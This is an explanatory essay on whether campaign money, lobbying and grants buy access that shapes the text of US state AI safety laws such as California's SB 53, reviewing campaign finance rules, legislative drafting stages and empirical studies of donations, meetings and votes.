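# Whether purchased political access shapes the content of AI safety legislation

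## What does it mean to buy access, and how could access shape a bill?

In American politics, buying access means spending money in a way that makes a lawmaker or senior aide more willing to hear one's case. Companies, unions, trade associations and rich individuals have long done this, and it is legal within wide limits. Since 2024 they have also done it over AI safety. State legislatures and Congress have taken up bills that would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to plan for the chance that a model causes mass deaths or enormous damage and to tell the government when something goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Some people suspect that developers and their investors bought access to weaken this legislation, while others suspect that the philanthropists who fund AI safety groups bought access to write it.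 Testing either suspicion requires the same kind of evidence.

### What the law allows

A campaign contribution is money that a donor gives directly to a candidate, a party or a political action committee (PAC), which is a group that collects donations and passes them on. Federal law caps contributions. According to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *Contribution limits*, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026. The primary and general elections count separately, so the usual total is $7,000. An established PAC that supports several candidates may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Donated goods and services count at their normal price. Corporations may not give to federal candidates, but the FEC explains that they may run a PAC that solicits a limited group of people and then contributes.

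Donors can give much more to parties than to candidates, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made parties a better route to a candidate. By six votes to three, it struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The cap had been $63,600 for most House races, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, compared the $7,000 limit on gifts to a candidate with the $500,000 that a donor can now put behind campaigns. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress may cap contributions to prevent bribery or its appearance, but that preventing "influence, ingratiation, gratitude, access, or the like" is not a permissible purpose for campaign finance limits.

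Seeing donors first is also not enough, by itself, to make a legislator guilty of federal bribery. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), a case about a former Virginia governor, the U.S. Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting, hosting an event or phoning a colleague does not count as an "official act" under bribery law without something more.

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Organisers commit to these terms under the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the form to two court cases, *Citizens United*, which in 2010 allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and *SpeechNow*, which followed it. Super PACs must report their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not name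 its own donors. The ban on coordination has an exception for door-to-door canvassing, which a 2024 FEC opinion lets outside groups coordinate with a candidate. The watchdog group CREW (2026) and the Campaign Legal Center went to court in May 2026 to overturn that opinion.

Lobbying is paid contact with officials, on a client's behalf, about laws and policy. Federal law does not limit how much a client may spend on lobbying and relies on disclosure instead. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter, and an organisation that does its own lobbying need not register if this costs $16,000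 or less a quarter. Those who register must report each quarter their lobbying income or spending to the nearest $10,000, the specific issues and bill numbers, the lobbyists' names, and whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies.

Lobbyists don't have to report which member or aide they met, when they met, or what they asked for. A chief executive who flies in to see a senator need not be named, and if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the executive's time, only the cost of the trip goes into the spending estimate. Twice a year, registrants and lobbyists also report their federal contributions of $200 or more and their payments for events in officials' honour. That report doesn't cover gifts to state candidates. This is a gap for anyone studying AI safety laws, because the ones in force are state laws and each state has its own rules on contributions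 and lobbying.

Access is the chance to make a case to a lawmaker or senior staff member in a meeting, call, event or drafting session. It is scarce. Liu (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, cites a finding from the late 1970s that the average House member spent 1.1 percent of the working week with interest group representatives, and a more recent field experiment in which congressional staff granted fewer than 30 percent of requests. Liu grants that access has little value in itself. It matters because it comes before drafting and committee work.

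Liu could observe access only for lobbyists with foreign clients, because a separate 1938 statute requires them to report which officials they contact. These lobbyists sought access almost exclusively from legislators to whom they had contributed. Contributors also succeeded in getting access more often than others, but only with legislators who shared their party and held similar views. Liu does not claim that the money caused the meetings, and it may not have, because political allies give and talk to one another anyway.

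Meetings have no posted price, so the sensible test of whether someone bought access is whether they would have got it as soon, and at as senior a level, without the money. The money may be a political contribution, super PAC spending, a lobbying fee, or a foundation grant that pays an advocacy group's staff to work at the state capitol.

### Where the words of a bill get settled

Access is useful only when someone can still change the bill's text. There are about six such points, and different people are present at each.

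Fewer people see a bill's first draft being written than any other stage. A legislator and an aide or two decide what the bill should do, and lawyers in a legislative office put it into statutory form. Outsiders whom the legislator trusts may supply the idea, the research or finished clauses. Political scientists call this help a legislative subsidy. California is more open about it than most places, because bills there can have outside "sponsors", organisations that promote a bill and often help to write it. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors of SB 53, the AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2025.

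When a bill reaches committee, more people can shape it, including the chair, the members, their staff and the lobbyists on each side. In Congress, members amend a bill at a session called a markup. Hearings are public, but the bill's author, the chair and lobbyists often agree on amendments beforehand. The SB 53 analysis lists Anthropic, a frontier developer, in favour, two industry groups against, and three more as "oppose unless amended", which in effect offers to negotiate over the bill's wording.

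The bill then goes to the floor, where the whole chamber may amend it and must vote on it. Party leaders and the bill's author largely control which amendments reach the floor. Votes at this stage can reveal little about disputes over the text. SB 53 had passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly's privacy committee 10–0. Legislators then narrowed it with thirteen listed changes "to address opposition concerns", and the committee took it up again on September 11, 2025, six days after the date of the new version. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The list does not identify who asked for each change.

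The fourth moment is a negotiation, either between the two chambers or with a governor. Leaders, the bill's authors and the governor's lawyers take part; no outsider has a right to be there, and there is usually no transcript. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through such a negotiation. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed on changes with the legislature before she signed. New Yorkers call such changes chapter amendments, which the legislature enacts afterwards in return for the governor's signature. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes their passage as a condition of Hochul's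 approval. She signed the act in December 2025, and a bill with the changes followed on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the second bill on March 27, 2026.

The governor or president, with a handful of advisers, decides whether to sign or veto a bill. A governor usually cannot rewrite a policy bill at this point, but everyone who negotiated it knew that a veto was possible.

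Agency rules come last and fill in what the statute leaves open. Agency staff write them, and the public may usually comment on a draft. Lawmakers decide in advance how much to leave to this stage. New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California instead removed a power that would have let its attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A company with good access to the legislature and poor access to the agency, or the reverse, has reason to care which one decides the details.

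### Three links

The claim that purchased access changed an AI safety law contains three separate claims. The first is that paying gave someone access they would otherwise have lacked. The second is that they used this access to propose particular words, or a particular change, to someone who could write them into the bill. The third is that those words or their substance are in the act and would not have been there without the proposal.

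A donor can change a bill through access that its donation didn't buy. In an invented example, a state senator sends her draft bill on AI accidents to all five companies that it would cover. One of them, Norvane, gave $5,000 to her last campaign, and the other four gave nothing. The draft requires a company to report within three days of when it "discovers" an accident. Norvane's lawyer writes back that the three days should start when the company "confirms" one, and the senator changes the word.

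Norvane's access clearly shaped the text, since the word is in its lawyer's email and then in the bill. But its $5,000 did not buy that access. The senator sent the same draft on the same day to four companies that gave nothing, choosing them for what they build. If a committee later restores "discovers", the lawyer's change will not have become law.

Suppose instead that she sent the draft only to Norvane, after its lobbyist raised the matter at a fundraiser. The email and the edit are the same as before, but the case that money bought the access is much stronger. That case depends on how the invitation came about, which is the part that disclosure law covers worst. It is just as hard to tell whether money bought access for a professor whose research centre depends on a foundation grant. The senator may have called the professor because of a report that the grant paid for, or because of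 thirty years of earlier work.

A super PAC that helps defeat an unfriendly legislator may change later bills without gaining access to any lawmaker. That is a reason for concern about money in politics, but showing it takes different evidence from showing that purchased access shapes bills.

### What an AI safety bill contains

The AI safety bills of 2024 to 2026 draw on a small set of provisions, and California's SB 53 contains most of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

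The bill covers frontier developers, which the version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defines as developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

California's bill requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, the company's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It sets no standard that the framework must meet, and other states have largely kept this reliance on plans that developers write themselves. According to Morrison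 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's requirements for frameworks and for reports on new models are identical to California's.

Incident reporting deadlines vary more. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. So does Illinois, where reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

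California requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, while Illinois requires an independent audit every year starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind. According to a summary by the bill tracker LegiScan, *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois act also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results.

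SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Penalties reach $1 million in California. Illinois caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law.

Nearly all of these parts depend on a number or definition that a short edit can change. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Without that condition, unauthorised access alone would be reportable. Someone with a good lawyer and twenty minutes with an aide could plausibly get a phrase like that added or removed, and few voters would hear of it.

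### Shaping, killing, delaying, overriding

Access can serve goals other than more favorable wording. An opponent may want to block the bill, delay it, or have it overridden by a law passed elsewhere.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader AI safety bill, in 2024. Anyone who persuaded him to do so, if anyone did, affected whether California had a law that year rather than what an enacted law said. Delay can mean holding a bill until the session ends or writing a later start date into it, and a later start date also changes the text. Defeat, or even the prospect of it, can also limit what a later bill covers. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 set out to follow their recommendations in a form that the committee's staff called "much narrower than its predecessor".

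A higher government can override a lower one's law through preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force, while a federal ceiling displaces them. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days as a floor, New York's 72-hour rule would survive, but if the 15 days were a ceiling, the New York rule would be displaced. A moratorium goes further and bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not Congress replaces those laws. Congress had tried and failed to impose one before Newsom signed SB 53. States can also preempt local law, and SB 53 displaces local regulation of frontier models.

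The text of a federal override determines whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state law and which state laws it spares. A company that cannot stop a state bill may find it worthwhile to seek access in Washington to influence those provisions, and the three links apply to the federal text as they do to a state bill.

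## Do campaign contributions buy votes or meetings?

Researchers have published dozens of studies of contributions and votes but far fewer of contributions and access, although access matters more in a dispute over a bill's wording. Votes are easier to study because Congress publishes how each member voted and the FEC publishes who gave to whom, while there is no comparable public record of meetings. Both kinds of study are complicated by the fact that donors choose whom they give to.

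### Why donations and votes match anyway

A House member whose district grows sugar beet might vote to keep sugar subsidies and receive campaign donations from sugar growers. She would vote that way without their money because the growers are her voters, and they give because they want to keep her in office. A researcher who compares her with a city colleague who gets no sugar money and votes against the subsidies will find a strong correlation between money and votes, even though no donation changed a vote.

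The same comparison can hide a real effect. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) describes a donor who gives nothing to reliable allies and spends everything on undecided legislators. Even if the money wins some of them over, the recipients may vote the donor's way no more often than the allies who got nothing. Legislators may also favor a donor who has given only to others, hoping to receive money next. Members who received money and members who didn't then behave alike, so the money appears to have had no effect. A donor can also wait until after the vote to give, which further complicates the comparison.

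*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) is the best-known review of whether PAC contributions predict votes in Congress. It covers nearly 40 articles, on subjects from dairy subsidies to the MX missile. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

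That tally counts estimates rather than studies, so a few studies with dozens of estimates dominate it. One study of 30 votes supplies 100 of the roughly 470 estimates in the table by Ansolabehere and his colleagues, and only six of those showed the expected effect. The record is more even when counted by study. Half of the 36 studies found a significant effect in at least half of their estimates, though most of these looked at a single industry or a handful of votes. But Ansolabehere and his colleagues had good reason to distrust most of the literature, whether it found an effect or not, because few of the studies dealt properly with the problem of friendly donors.

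So the three researchers ran their own test, using scores from 1978 to 1994 by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that rates House members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. With ordinary controls for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from union PACs with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points. When the researchers compared each member only with the same member at other times, which removes the influence of the member's long-held beliefs, the effects of money disappeared. Scores from five other groups, including a union federation and an environmental organisation, showed the same basic pattern.

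This is good evidence that contributions don't shift how a member votes on business or labor issues over two years. It is weaker evidence about any one vote, because each score averages 12 to 20 bills that the Chamber thought important, and a favor on one obscure amendment would hardly change the score.

### Why is there so little money?

The paper's title comes from a question the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972. If contributions buy policy, they cost very little compared with what they return. Candidates, parties and organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million and received about $134 billion in contracts. One set of estimates implied that $192,000 of sugar industry contributions in 1985 had secured subsidies worth more than $5 billion over five years.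 Returns that high should attract far more money, but 40 percent of the 500 largest companies had no PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption, like giving to a charity or a public radio station. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion total, in gifts that averaged $115, too small for donors to expect a subsidy in return. Even among 94 top executives at 12 large corporations, political gifts came to about 0.05 percent of pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns.

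The argument is out of date in one respect, because independent spending on elections has grown. PACs spent only about $20 million this way in 2000. According to Kalla and Broockman, independent groups spent more than $1 billion in 2012, after *Citizens United*.

It also explains individuals' contributions better than companies'. Corporate PACs behave like investors, as the 2003 review acknowledges, favoring likely winners, committee chairs and party leaders. Kalla and Broockman cite several studies with the same pattern. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall found that firms more exposed to regulation give more to incumbents, and that groups give more to legislators in powerful positions. Justin Grimmer and Eleanor Neff Powell found that when legislators lose a committee seat, the companies that committee regulates tend to cut their contributions. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable* cites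 earlier studies in which committee assignments, majority status and leadership posts affect who receives contributions.

The finding about lost committee seats is the most telling, because losing a seat changes how much a conversation with a legislator is worth but not her opinions. Still, this is evidence of what donors think they are paying for, and they could be wrong. Awad (2025) notes in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* that scholars have used contributions data to infer the strategies of interest groups, on the view that access to allies and to powerful members is worth more. Inferences about donors' strategies don't prove that the contributions worked.

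### An experiment on 191 congressional offices

To find out whether contributions buy votes or meetings, researchers would have to vary the money, or at least legislators' knowledge of it, and hold everything else fixed. In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman varied that knowledge with the help of CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with around 3.5 million members that was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The sample was all 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each of their districts, CREDO found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and agreed to attend a meeting.

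The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three that were similar in the member's ideology, seniority, environmental voting record and other traits, then picked one office in each group at random. CREDO emailed the schedulers of those 64 offices to ask for a meeting with "local campaign donors", described in the body of the message as "active political donors". The emails to the other 127 offices were identical except that they used the phrases "local constituents" and "concerned constituents" instead. CREDO asked for half an hour with the member or, failing that, with a senior aide, and it sent one reminder if no reply came within three business days. CREDO staff followed a script for every later exchange to avoid accidentally treating the two groups differently.

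The emails included no names or amounts. These people were identified only as donors, not as donors to the member in question. There was no deception, because the people who came in both groups had donated.

Before looking at the results, the researchers ranked the people an office might send, from the member down to a local caseworker. The table shows the share of offices that sent someone at each rank or higher.

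| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
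| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

(The article's prose gives 56.7 and 51.6 percent as the shares that scheduled any meeting. Its own table makes clear that these are the shares that scheduled none.)

Describing a group as donors made little difference to whether an office would meet it, but a large difference to who came. Donor groups were more than three times as likely to meet someone senior, meaning a person who can tell a member what to do about a bill. These results rest on small counts. Twelve of the 64 donor groups saw a senior official, against seven of the 127 constituent groups, and only eight groups in the whole experiment met a member of Congress. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

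The most obvious explanation for the label's effect is that offices hoped for money, but Kalla and Broockman list others. Staff may have assumed that donors know more about policy, care more about the issue, or are a better guide to what party activists think. In *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a short summary of the study, they add that offices may have taken the mention of donations as a veiled threat. Staff may also have thought that an organisation that mentions its donors is a serious one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kalla and Broockman argue that the consequence is the same in every case, since people who can't afford to donate can't use the label. That seems right as a point about equality, but the explanation matters more for the claim that money *bought* access, because an office that meets donors because it expects them to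 be well informed is not selling access, even if it is mistaken about them.

The study has considerable limits because it covered only one organisation, one bill, one party and one summer. Every attendee lived locally, so the results don't show whether a donor from outside the district gets preference over a constituent who gives nothing. The emails described to each member what "his base" wanted, so the requests appeared to come from allies, and an opponent's donors might have fared worse. The researchers expect that people who hand over large checks in person would get at least as much preference as strangers labelled as donors. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

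The experiment also did not show that the meetings changed anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and several of them had offices that never answered the emails. With so few cosponsors, an effect of the meetings could easily have gone undetected.

### Other evidence on who gets in

A later experiment seems to contradict this one, but the two results may not conflict much. Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022), in *More than Mere Access*, gave 436 congressional staffers a description of a request and varied who was making it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. The staffers were no more willing to meet a donor or a lobbyist than a constituent. The survey asked how likely staff were to take a meeting, and on that question Kalla and Broockman found only a small difference, which could have been chance. The gap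 in 2013 was in the rank of the person who attended. Another possible explanation is that people answering a survey know which answer looks better, whereas the schedulers in 2013 did not know they were being studied.

The survey did find an advantage for think tanks on a staffer's own side of politics. Staffers were more likely to use information from these think tanks and to recommend acting on it, and they took it to be representative of what constituents wanted. The effect was particularly strong among staffers with strong partisan or ideological views. Funders of sympathetic think tanks may therefore get more for their money than campaign donors do, and their spending would not appear in contribution records.

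Liu's work on lobbyists for foreign clients showed that contributors get in more often only with like-minded legislators of their own party. Liu used software to sort thousands of disclosure reports from 1998 to 2019 into successful and unsuccessful requests. Contributors had an easier time reaching legislators personally, as opposed to their staff. This matches the 2013 experiment rather well and comes from professional lobbyists making real requests over a much longer period, but it is still a correlation.

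Campaign contributions can't be the only way to get a meeting. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (2025) reports surprisingly little overlap between organisations that lobby and organisations that spend on campaigns. Many lobbying organisations must be getting their meetings some other way, perhaps through a hired lobbyist's old friendships or because they have information the office needs.

### Sugar, insurance and share prices

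If contributions get donors better meetings, the benefits should eventually appear in policy or in company accounts. Studies disagree about whether they do.

The clearest positive result comes from votes on the federal sugar program, which raises prices through import quotas and other controls and costs American consumers $3 billion or more a year, or roughly $10 per person. In 2013 a House amendment to cut the program back failed 206 to 221, and in 2018 a similar amendment failed 137 to 278. Between the two votes, the sugar industry raised its contributions to House incumbents by more than half after inflation. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2022) treats the two amendments as the same question in order to compare each district with itself. Its estimates come from the 93 districts whose vote changed. In those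 districts, a representative with no sugar money had about a 75 percent chance of voting for reform, compared with around 20 percent for one who received $15,500.

This design rules out the sugar beet problem, since a district that always favored the subsidy drops out of the comparison. The result also held among only the 53 members who voted both times and switched, and when the analysis counted only money that arrived before the vote. Other things that changed between 2013 and 2018 are much harder to rule out, including lobbying. In 2013 candy companies had spent nearly as much on lobbying as the sugar industry, but by 2018 the sugar industry was outspending them by almost two to one. Members who switched may have been responding to lobbyists rather than to contributions.

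In 32 districts, a new member reversed a predecessor's vote for reform, and sugar contributions there rose by around 300 percent. The industry may have persuaded these members, or it may have identified those who were already friendly to it.

Grier and colleagues sensibly suggest that the results are mixed because studies differ in scope. Studies that use broad measures, such as total business PAC money and a business voting score, tend to find no effect once they compare the same members over time. Studies of a narrow issue where one industry has an obvious stake tend to find one, and the older studies in the 2003 review fit this pattern too. Sugar is a very favorable case for finding an effect because the benefits go to a few firms, voters barely notice the costs, and almost nobody funds the other side. The three largest candy companies gave House incumbents $152,900 in 2018, while the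 sugar industry gave more than $5.2 million.

State legislators have enacted the AI safety laws, and the insurance industry offers a test of whether campaign contributions influence state policy. In *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021) studied insurance because it is one of the biggest players in state politics. They compared states with themselves before and after changes in campaign finance law, using objective measures of how regulation treated insurers. Relaxing contribution limits did not lead to more favorable treatment. This counts against the idea that looser rules on contributions translate directly into looser regulation, but it doesn't show that insurers lack influence. If they already got what they wanted through lobbying or within the old limits, changing the limits would make little difference.

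A more recent paper on the same industry, Wen's *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, suggests the opposite. Wen followed health insurers state by state from 2002 to 2022. In states with a history of corruption, insurers that donated more collected more in premiums from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programs for older and poorer people, and regulators were less likely to order them to correct problems after a financial examination. Wen then used *McDonnell v. United States*, the 2016 Supreme Court ruling that made bribery cases harder to bring, as a natural experiment. After the ruling, donations rose faster in high-corruption states, and insurers' premiums from public programs there grew by about $15 million relative to other states.

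The $15 million is an estimate of what happened after the ruling, not of what a donation buys. If public insurance spending was growing faster in those states for some other reason, the comparison would overstate the ruling's effect. The favors Wen describes are also granted one firm at a time, by state officials with wide discretion over who gets contracts and how closely to examine a company's books. Rewarding a donor that way is easier than writing a statute that applies to the whole industry.

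The broadest test uses share prices instead of policy outcomes. If a company gains when a politician it has backed takes office, investors should bid up its shares when that politician wins. According to Kellogg Insight (2017), shareholders know whom companies supported, so their expectations are a reasonable proxy for what the companies will get. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch report on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. In very close races where a firm had backed only one candidate, whether that candidate won or lost made no difference to the firm's share price. They found almost the same result when they tracked share prices against betting odds during Senate campaigns.

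The study rules out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a firm's value for each additional winning candidate its PAC supported. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.3 percent is $300 million, while a PAC may give a candidate only $5,000 per election. The study therefore excludes large effects on the average firm, but it acknowledges that returns could still far exceed contributions. A change to one definition in one bill could be worth a great deal to a large company without showing up in its share price.

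Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, applied much the same method to close special elections to Congress and got a very different result. Firms that had backed the winner outperformed firms that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their equity value. Special elections suit this method because a single seat changes hands on a day when little else in politics is moving share prices. But they are rare, and estimates from few elections tend to vary widely. It is hard to believe that one more friendly member of Congress is typically worth even 1.7 percent of a company, and the much larger study deserves more weight as a guide to the usual case.

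### How far does "access rather than votes" hold?

Political scientists often sum up this literature by saying that money buys access, not votes. The claim that it doesn't buy votes is well supported for broad voting records but doubtful for narrow issues. The claim that it buys access rests on a single good field experiment. Liu's records and the habits of corporate donors are consistent with that claim, but neither could establish it alone. The experiment supports only the more modest claim that an office is more likely to send someone senior to meet people when it knows they have donated.

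Contributions may also affect how much work legislators do, not only how they vote or whom they meet. *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior* (Parmigiani, 2025) found that members of Congress who depend on a more concentrated set of donors sponsor fewer bills, speak less on the floor and appear less often as committee witnesses. The pattern is stronger for bills on redistribution, such as health and social welfare. This is a correlation, and inactive members may just attract fewer donors. If the relationship is partly causal, though, a donor who wants a bill to fail could benefit from a member who does little.

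Studies of contributions and votes also miss influence on the content of bills that pass easily. Nobody in the California Senate voted against SB 53, so there were no marginal votes to buy and such a study would have nothing to measure. When the dispute is over wording, a meeting with a senior aide is worth more than a promise from a member who was going to vote yes anyway. Kalla and Broockman's experiment did not track what chiefs of staff did after the meetings, so it left open whether better access leads to influence.

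## How can a meeting turn into words in a law?

Political scientists have three main accounts of how a meeting with donors can lead a legislator's office to change a bill. Under exchange, the lobbyist offers the legislator something she wants, usually campaign money, in return for a vote or a favor. Under persuasion, the lobbyist tells her something she didn't know, and she changes her mind. Under subsidy, proposed by Hall and Deardorff (2006) in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, the lobbyist does part of the work of a legislator who already agreed. This third account matters most for a bill's wording, because the lobbyist who does the work often writes the clause.

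### Trading and persuading

Neither side can sue if the other breaks a deal to trade money for votes, so scholars have had to explain why such deals would hold at all, for instance through reputations built up over years. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study of farm legislation by Thomas Stratmann, which implied that farm PACs could buy a vote for an extra $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during debate on the 1990 one. Either legislators were selling their votes for very little or the money was doing something else. Trading money for votes also doesn't easily explain why PACs give most to legislators who already agree with them, or why congressional offices regularly meet with think tanks and charities that have no PAC and few members to mobilise.

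Persuasion is a better explanation for the think tanks, which at least have information to offer. But a lobbyist who stands to gain has a reason to slant the information they give. Persuasion also makes most sense with undecided legislators, but lobbyists tend to spend their time with allies. As early as 1963, a study of trade policy by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter reported that lobbyists mostly called on their strong supporters and acted as a "service bureau" for them. More systematic research has since found the same tendency.

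State records offer some support for the idea that lobbying works by persuasion. In *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Cameron (2019) used more than 50,000 annual spending reports from twelve states and found that groups spend more on lobbying when the legislature is further from their own views, as they would if they had to convince a hostile audience. But the reports don't record whom the lobbyists met, and a group facing a hostile legislature might also spend more to help its few allies there keep working on its issue. Hall and Deardorff suggested that single-issue groups might do this when their prospects worsened.

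Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds. They expect this when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly uncommon. The California Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 was far from meeting these conditions. A governor who hasn't decided whether to sign a bill comes closer to meeting them.

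### One office with 100 hours

The subsidy model assumes that legislators care about several issues, must work on each to make progress, and don't have time to do as much as they would like on all of them. Lobbyists are specialists who can provide them with policy analysis, labor and political intelligence, such as a count of likely votes.

Suppose an office has 100 staff hours to divide between issue A, say an AI safety bill, and issue B, which stands for everything else. The legislator puts a weight of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, and her satisfaction is

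0.3 ln(A) + 0.7 ln(B),

where A and B are the hours of work done on each issue and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra hour on an issue worth less than the one before. One more hour on A is worth 0.3/A, and one more on B is worth 0.7/B. The office does best when these two values are equal, because otherwise it would gain by moving an hour from one issue to the other. They are equal at 30 hours on A and 70 on B.

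A group that favors the AI bill now offers 40 hours of its own lawyers' and analysts' time, which the office can use only on A. The total rises to 140 hours. The legislator's preferences haven't changed, so she still wants 30 percent of the total, now 42 hours, spent on A. The group does 40 of those hours. Her own staff do the other two and spend their remaining 98 hours on B.

No one has changed the legislator's mind, but people outside her office now do nearly all the work on the AI bill. If that work includes drafting, they will also write most of the bill's text.

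The group's 40 hours raised the work done on A by only 12, because the office moved 28 of its own hours to B. The appendix to Hall and Deardorff gives the general rule that each donated hour increases the work on A by a fraction of an hour, equal to the share of her resources the legislator would have spent on A anyway. Here that share is 0.3. The rule holds only while her staff still do some of the work on A.

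Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually takes work from the legislator and her staff as well as the lobbyist, because a lobbyist can't offer an amendment in committee or call in a favor from another legislator. In their example, a lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, and the legislator has an assistant drop other work to help develop the details, write a speech and build support. They compare this to a matching grant, in which the donor's contribution grows with the recipient's.

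If the group gives one hour for every hour that the staff spend on A, each staff hour on A produces two hours of work. With logarithmic satisfaction, the staff still split their time 30–70 between A and B, because each staff hour now adds more work on A but the office also already has more of it, and the two effects cancel out. A gets 60 hours of work and B gets 70.

| | Staff hours on A | Donated hours on A | Total on A | Total on B |
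|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 hours given outright | 2 | 40 | 42 | 98 |
| One hour given per staff hour | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The match takes 30 hours of the group's time and raises the work on A by 30, so it is a much better deal than the gift.

Issue B loses no staff time only because of the logarithm. If the legislator were more willing to trade progress on one issue for progress on the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 instead of 1, she would move about 16 staff hours from B to A to collect more of the match. A would then get about 92 hours and B only 54. Some other issue loses attention in that case, and Hall and Deardorff point out that neither the legislator nor her staff is likely to know which one.

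### Who gets the help

Under the matching version, the group donates one hour of work for each hour a legislator would spend on A, so a legislator who would spend 60 hours receives 60 more. An opponent would spend her own hours working against the group. The group should therefore lobby its allies, especially those who would spend the most time on A.

This result is less clear in the gift version. If the group offers 40 free hours to an office that would have spent only five on A, the office takes them all and drops its own five. Work on A rises by 35 hours, nearly three times the gain in the office that cares more about A. Most of that work would surely go to waste, since nobody in the office would bother to take the amendment to committee, and this is a good reason to prefer the matching version.

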